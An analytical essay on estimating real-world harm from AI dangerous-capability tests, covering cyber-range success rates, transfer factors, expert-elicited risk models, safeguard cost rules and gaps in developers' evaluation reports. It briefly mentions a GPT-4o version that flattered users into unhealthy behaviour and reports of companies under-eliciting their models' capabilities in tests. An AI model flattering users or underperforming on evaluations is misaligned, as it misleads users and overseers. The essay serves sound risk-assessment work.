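2. *Shrink.* The evaluator believes that the true rates of the configurations have a standard deviation of 10 points. The beta prior used earlier for this case gives (6 + 5)/(20 + 10), or 37%, with a 90% range from 23% to 51%.
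3. *Apply a transfer factor*, the success rate in the field divided by the success rate in the test. The planner's central value is 0.2, with a 90% range from 0.05 to 0.8. The success rate in the field is then 7.3%.
4. *Subtract the baseline.* Attackers without AI succeed 2% of the time, so the model adds 5.3 percentage points.
5. *Multiply by attempts.* There would be 100 attacks a year without AI and 300 with it, and each success costs $1 million. On the original 100 attacks, the model adds $5.3 million. The other 200 would not have happened without it, so there is no baseline to subtract, and they add $14.7 million.

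The added harm is $20 million a year. The planner would have predicted $178 million using the recorded 60% and the same number of attacks.

The transfer factor has the least evidence behind it. Measuring it would require running the same agent against test networks and real ones, and no such comparison seems to be public. The range above is loosely based on the earlier calculation for a 32-step attack, where defenders cut the success rate to between about half and 3% of its original value, depending on how alert they were. The top of the range is higher than half because some firms have nobody watching. The factor could exceed 1 if the test network is better protected than the real ones.

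A fixed factor also fails when the test is too easy. Two models that succeed every time on the copied network would get the same estimated success rate in the field, even if one of them is much better at avoiding defenders.

### Which input matters most

The table varies one input at a time over its 90% range and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input | Central value | 90% range | Added harm per year |
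|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected success rate in the test | 37% | 23% to 51% | $12 million to $29 million |
| Transfer factor | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.8 | $3.5 million to $86 million |
| Success rate without AI | 2% | 1% to 4% | $21 million to $18 million |
| Attacks with AI | 300 | 100 to 900 | $5 million to $64 million |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $0.5 million to $2 million | $10 million to $40 million |

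If the errors are independent and roughly follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the combined 90% range runs from about $1 million to $150 million. The transfer factor accounts for about half of that spread and the number of attacks for about a third. The test success rate, the only input the evaluator measured, accounts for about 4%.

More runs on the copied network would therefore do little to narrow the range. Even if the evaluator knew the success rate there exactly, the top of the range would fall only to about $145 million. Tests on networks with live defenders would be a better use of the money. If those tests narrowed the transfer factor to between 0.1 and 0.4, the combined range would shrink to between $3 million and $100 million.

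The average of the distribution is about $40 million, twice the central estimate, because a few very bad combinations raise it. A planner comparing expected harm with the cost of a safeguard needs this average.

### Risk models built on expert judgement

A quantitative risk model does the same calculation in more detail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) divides the work into *scenario building*, which lays out a path from a capability to a harm, and *risk estimation*, which assigns probabilities and sizes of harm to the steps. The hardest task is turning a test score into those probabilities. An early pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), asked cybersecurity experts to estimate such probabilities from results on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles.

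Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. The project, led by SaferAI, had six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the steps of an attack, and the damage.
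3. Estimate these quantities for a world without useful AI.
4. Choose tests whose scores could indicate how much AI changes them. The team used Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws.
5. Ask experts for new values, assuming an AI that can solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Draw random values from the experts' ranges many thousands of times to get a distribution of yearly harm.

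The most fully documented scenario is ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. Without AI, the best guesses are 10 criminal gangs, 200 attempts per gang each year, a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million of damage, which gives

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

Each of these numbers depends on further guesses. Murray and colleagues got 10 gangs by starting with about 700 groups that rent ransomware from its makers, then multiplying by rough shares for gang size, victim size, type of extortion and means of entry. Their range is 1 to 40. The 6.4% is the product of the chances of success at nine steps. The hardest step, running code on the victim's machines, has a 50% chance. As a check, they calculated that each gang member would take about $210,000 a year in ransom before costs, which they considered plausible.

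A test also has to start at the same point as an "attempt" in the model. An attempt there begins once a gang has found a firm with a vulnerable website, and the gang then gets in 60% of the time. In AISI's range The Last Ones, the agent started inside the network, and for an attacker in that position the model's figures imply a success rate of almost 11%. Comparing a score from that range with the model's 6.4%, which counts failures to get in, would overstate what AI adds.

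With the best AI of late 2025, the most likely yearly harm in this scenario was $103 million, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. With an AI that solved every task in both tests, it was $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The $102 million estimate without AI multiplies single best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, so their closeness doesn't mean that AI added nothing.

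These two ranges come from simulated experts, versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five invented professional backgrounds. Murray and colleagues had approached 43 human experts, and nine took part. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates per scenario, in two rounds, so the human experts covered only this scenario, while the simulated experts also covered the other eight. The two groups' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers and the amount of damage were up to 70% lower, and in some comparisons the two groups' estimates of the total increase in harm differed by more than a factor of ten.

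In two of the nine scenarios, estimated harm fell when attackers got AI. The simulated experts reasoned that the tools would cause friction or mislead their users. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline ranges. This lowered the average, so an apparent protective effect of AI can come partly from the shape of the estimated ranges.

The weakest step is converting a test score into an attacker's chances of success. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no verifiable data connect the two. They used Cybench scores to estimate the size of ransom payments because some of the Cybench puzzles involve encryption, although they doubted that the two were closely related. In the LessWrong discussion *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a member of the modelling team says that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation and plans to add cyber ranges and the reading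 of transcripts. Cybench also has little room left to measure further progress, because the top score had reached 82% by the end of 2025, compared with 55% for the best model in the study.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They left out improvements in defence and assumed that attackers could get past any safeguards. The model is still useful because experts can use it to find exactly where they disagree. Two experts who disagree about whether there is a "serious risk" may find that they differ only on the number of gangs. No single factor dominated the uncertainty in the nine scenarios, so the transfer factor won't always matter as much as it did in the invented example.

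Data are better for cyberattacks than for biology. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calibrates a cyber model with public incident data and results from cyber ranges. It applies the same structure to biological weapons but finds the evidence too limited to support even a minimum figure. Experts can estimate a figure where data are missing, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that the limits of expert judgement for this purpose are underexplored.

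### Corrections that go too far

An evaluator can easily correct for the same problem twice. Suppose an earlier model scored 60% on the copied network and later succeeded in 6% of real attacks. The ratio of 0.1 already accounts for false successes and lucky selection. If the evaluator multiplies a similar new model's corrected score of 37% by this ratio, the estimate is 3.7%, whereas the earlier model's results suggest 6%. Refusals can cause the same error. They lower the score of a model tested with its safeguards on, so an analyst who then multiplies that score by the attackers' chance of evading the safeguards counts the safeguards' effect twice.

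Shrinkage goes wrong when the comparable cases are older and weaker models. On AISI's hardest range, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11. An analyst who expected Astra to resemble its predecessors, and used a prior with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 10 points, would have estimated its success rate at 62%, although 11 successes in 11 runs are hard to reconcile with any rate below about 72%. A prior should come from other configurations of the same model, or from a forecast that includes the trend. If the new results would be very unlikely under the prior, the prior is probably wrong.

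The third error is to treat routes that nobody tested as closed. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model it by placing all dangers on one scale of severity. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it can never exceed the true level. If the tests are equally sensitive everywhere, with sensitivity k, the chance of noticing that a model at level y has passed a threshold y* is

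1 − exp(−k(y − y*)).

With k = 1, the evaluator notices that the model has passed the threshold 39% of the time when it is half a level past and 86% of the time when it is two levels past. On average, the estimate is about one level too low. Where the scale has no tests, k is zero, and a model can move through that whole stretch without anyone noticing.

The model assumes that tests never exaggerate, so it covers only underestimation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) nevertheless considers underestimation the usual error for worst cases. It cites OpenAI's tests in April 2025, which reportedly missed that a version of GPT-4o flattered users so much that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour. This is consistent with the evidence that tests overstate practical effect, because a test can overstate how often a tested attack would work in the field and still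 miss a worse attack.

In the worked example, the $20 million covers only thefts by the tested route. If attackers could also use the model to trick employees into giving up passwords, the planner should estimate losses from that route separately, with a wide range, rather than leave them at zero.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

A planner rarely needs a precise estimate to decide on a single safeguard. The safeguard is worth adding if

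p × L × s > C,

where p is the probability of the harm, L the loss if it occurs, s the share of the expected loss that the safeguard prevents, and C its cost. That cost includes the legitimate work it blocks. If the cost is 1, the loss 200 and the share one half, the safeguard pays off whenever p is above 1/(200 × 0.5), or 1%. An estimate of 5% and an estimate of 50% therefore lead to the same act, and a long argument between their supporters would change nothing.

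The argument does matter for more expensive measures. Suppose a stronger safeguard costs 20 and prevents 90% of the loss. It costs 19 more than the first safeguard and prevents another 40% of the loss, so it is the better choice only if p × 200 × 0.4 exceeds 19, which requires p to be above about 24%. The planner should choose the cheap safeguard if p is 5% and the strong one if p is 50%. More testing is worth paying for when the range of estimates includes one of these thresholds.

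When the harm consists of many separate attacks, the expected yearly harm replaces p × L. In the worked example, the expected harm is $40 million a year, so a safeguard that prevents half of it is worth up to $20 million a year. A planner who used the central estimate of $20 million would value the same safeguard at only $10 million a year and would wrongly reject it if it cost $15 million.

The probability in the rule must be the probability of the harm, which is very different from the success rate in a trial. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, written before any large laboratory trial, argued that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Companies therefore keep making harder tests and never reach one that would justify costly action. The essay proposed agreeing in advance on a convincing test, in which novices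 would get $50,000 and have to make a relatively harmless virus entirely by themselves. It then asked whether a success rate of 5% or 50% should be alarming.

Answering that question with the decision rule requires a few more numbers. If 5% of novices could finish the work with a model and almost none could without it, the danger would depend on how many people would try to cause an epidemic. If a thousand novices tried, about 50 would succeed, and if only one tried, the chance of a success would be 5%. Either would justify strong safeguards if the loss were large enough.

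The rule also works poorly when the possible loss is very large. If L were a million instead of 200, the threshold would be 2 in a million, and no test could show that the probability was lower. Planners following the rule would then adopt almost any safeguard, whatever the evaluators found. They have to compare safeguards by how much expected harm each one prevents for the same money.

Irreversible decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, need more caution than the formula implies, because it leaves out the value of waiting for better evidence.

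### Caution in the estimate or in the rule

Under this rule, the large loss already justifies caution, so the probability can be a best estimate. The alternative is to build caution into the probability by reporting the top of the range or choosing pessimistic inputs.

The main argument against padding estimates in this way is that it makes risks impossible to compare. Suppose the true probability is 1% for a biological attack and 4% for an equally harmful cyberattack. If the biologists multiply their estimate by ten and the cyber experts double theirs, the planner sees 10% and 8% and gives priority to the biological attack, even though the cyberattack is four times as likely. Padding can also trigger a safeguard that isn't worth its cost. With the 1% threshold, a true probability of 0.3% doesn't justify action, but multiplying it by five gives 1.5%, which triggers the safeguard. Forecasters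 also can't learn from a padded forecast that turns out too high, because they made it too high on purpose.

The case for cautious estimates is based partly on how organisations behave. Many have no rule for weighing losses, and managers may read "5%" as "it won't happen". An evaluator who can't influence the decision may see a cautious figure as the only protection against these problems. A best estimate also requires someone to guess the transfer factor, which gives a developer who wants to release a model more room to choose convenient inputs. A bound such as "this model can do the task at least sometimes" depends less on guesswork.

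Pressure can also push estimates upward. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* cites experts who point out that security vendors have an incentive to stress severe consequences, even when they privately expect only a fraction of the harm. A convention that rewards high estimates would strengthen that incentive.

On balance, it is better to build caution into the rule for deciding on safeguards than into the capability estimate, provided such a rule exists and the people who apply it have written down the loss they are guarding against. If there is no such rule, the evaluator should report the best estimate and the upper bound together.

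### "Cannot rule out"

AI developers mostly set *safety thresholds* instead of calculating expected harm. These are levels of capability at which they promise more safeguards, and they then judge whether a model has reached one. Since tests can't prove that a capability is absent, some developers add the safeguards when they can no longer rule it out.

In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could help a novice make a biological weapon, but it couldn't rule this out, so it released the model with stronger protections, called ASL-3. It decided that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 was below the threshold and didn't need these protections. Under the decision rule, the choice for Opus 4 was sensible if the possible loss was huge and the protections were a fairly small burden. In that case, Anthropic didn't need to know whether the probability that the model could help was 5%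 or 50%.

But "cannot rule out" could describe a 0.1% chance or a 40% chance, and whether it applies depends on the quality of the tests as well as on the model. A developer that fails to draw out its model's full ability may wrongly believe it has ruled out the danger. As models pass more tests, the phrase will also apply to nearly every new release, and it will no longer help anyone choose between a modest safeguard and an expensive one.

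Anthropic's later thresholds separate some of these cases by distinguishing help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2). A novel weapon could cause a much larger loss, so the decision rule would require safeguards at a much lower probability. If the loss in the earlier example were a hundred times larger, the threshold would fall from 1% to 0.01%. Current tests can't come close to ruling out a probability that small, so planners should be least reassured by an absence of evidence for CB-2 capability.

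A model meets OpenAI's High level in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. This level and the Critical level in cybersecurity, which OpenAI assigned to GPT-6 Astra, describe what a model can do, not how much harm to expect. Astra's rating doesn't depend on how many attackers can access its full abilities, although this would greatly affect the harm.

Murray and colleagues criticise this approach because it never measures the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much risk a safeguard removes or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes misuse thresholds based on expected harm, which would also account for how a developer releases a model. This would be a clear improvement for cyberattacks, but capability levels will probably have to suffice for now in biology, where even a minimum figure can't be estimated.

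### What developers' reports leave out

A threshold can only build trust if outsiders can see how the test results led to the judgement. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that outsiders usually can't. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on most of the biology tests OpenAI reported, but the company didn't explain why this fell short of the threshold or what result would have crossed it. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests but gave no human scores for comparison.

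Stein-Perlman also found signs that companies were not getting their models to perform as well as they could. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for a version of Claude that METR had scored at 0.51. On another such test, Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15, then about 0.72 after it counted several attempts instead of one. He picked these cases because they were bad, so they don't show how common the problem was.

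A more systematic comparison supports much of the criticism. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a reporting standard that appeared after all three. For more than two thirds of the criteria, at least one report gave at least some of the required information. A report's account of any single test usually met far fewer criteria, so the companies could improve their reports considerably by adopting each other's practices. But no report gave an example question, fully described how the testers had elicited the model's abilities, or stated what result would have proved its conclusion wrong.

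Missing details can hide a change in capability. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which made the test, recommends a harder format in which the model has to find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

These gaps also appear in reports on other capabilities. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published test results, mostly on general abilities, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports also omit the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

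A report that let readers follow the reasoning would contain:

- the attacker and the harm the test is about, with the results that would raise or lower concern, fixed before the first run
- the exact model version, tools, time limits and safeguards, with every configuration tried and the number of runs of each
- recorded and corrected scores, with ranges, and the results of people without AI
- the assumed transfer factor, baseline and number of attempts, and the reasons for each
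- the best estimate, any margin added to it, and the cost and loss used in the decision
- who did the testing, what access they had, and where they disagreed with the conclusion

Some of this could help an attacker. STREAM allows a developer to withhold sensitive details if an outside party confirms them.

Reed and colleagues found no report that stated what result would prove its conclusion wrong. A report can state this without revealing secrets. The planner in the worked example could predict that attackers with the model will succeed about 22 times in a year, with a 90% range of roughly 4 to 130. If investigators then counted 2 successes or 300, the planner would know that an input was badly wrong, and would check the transfer factor and the number of attacks first.
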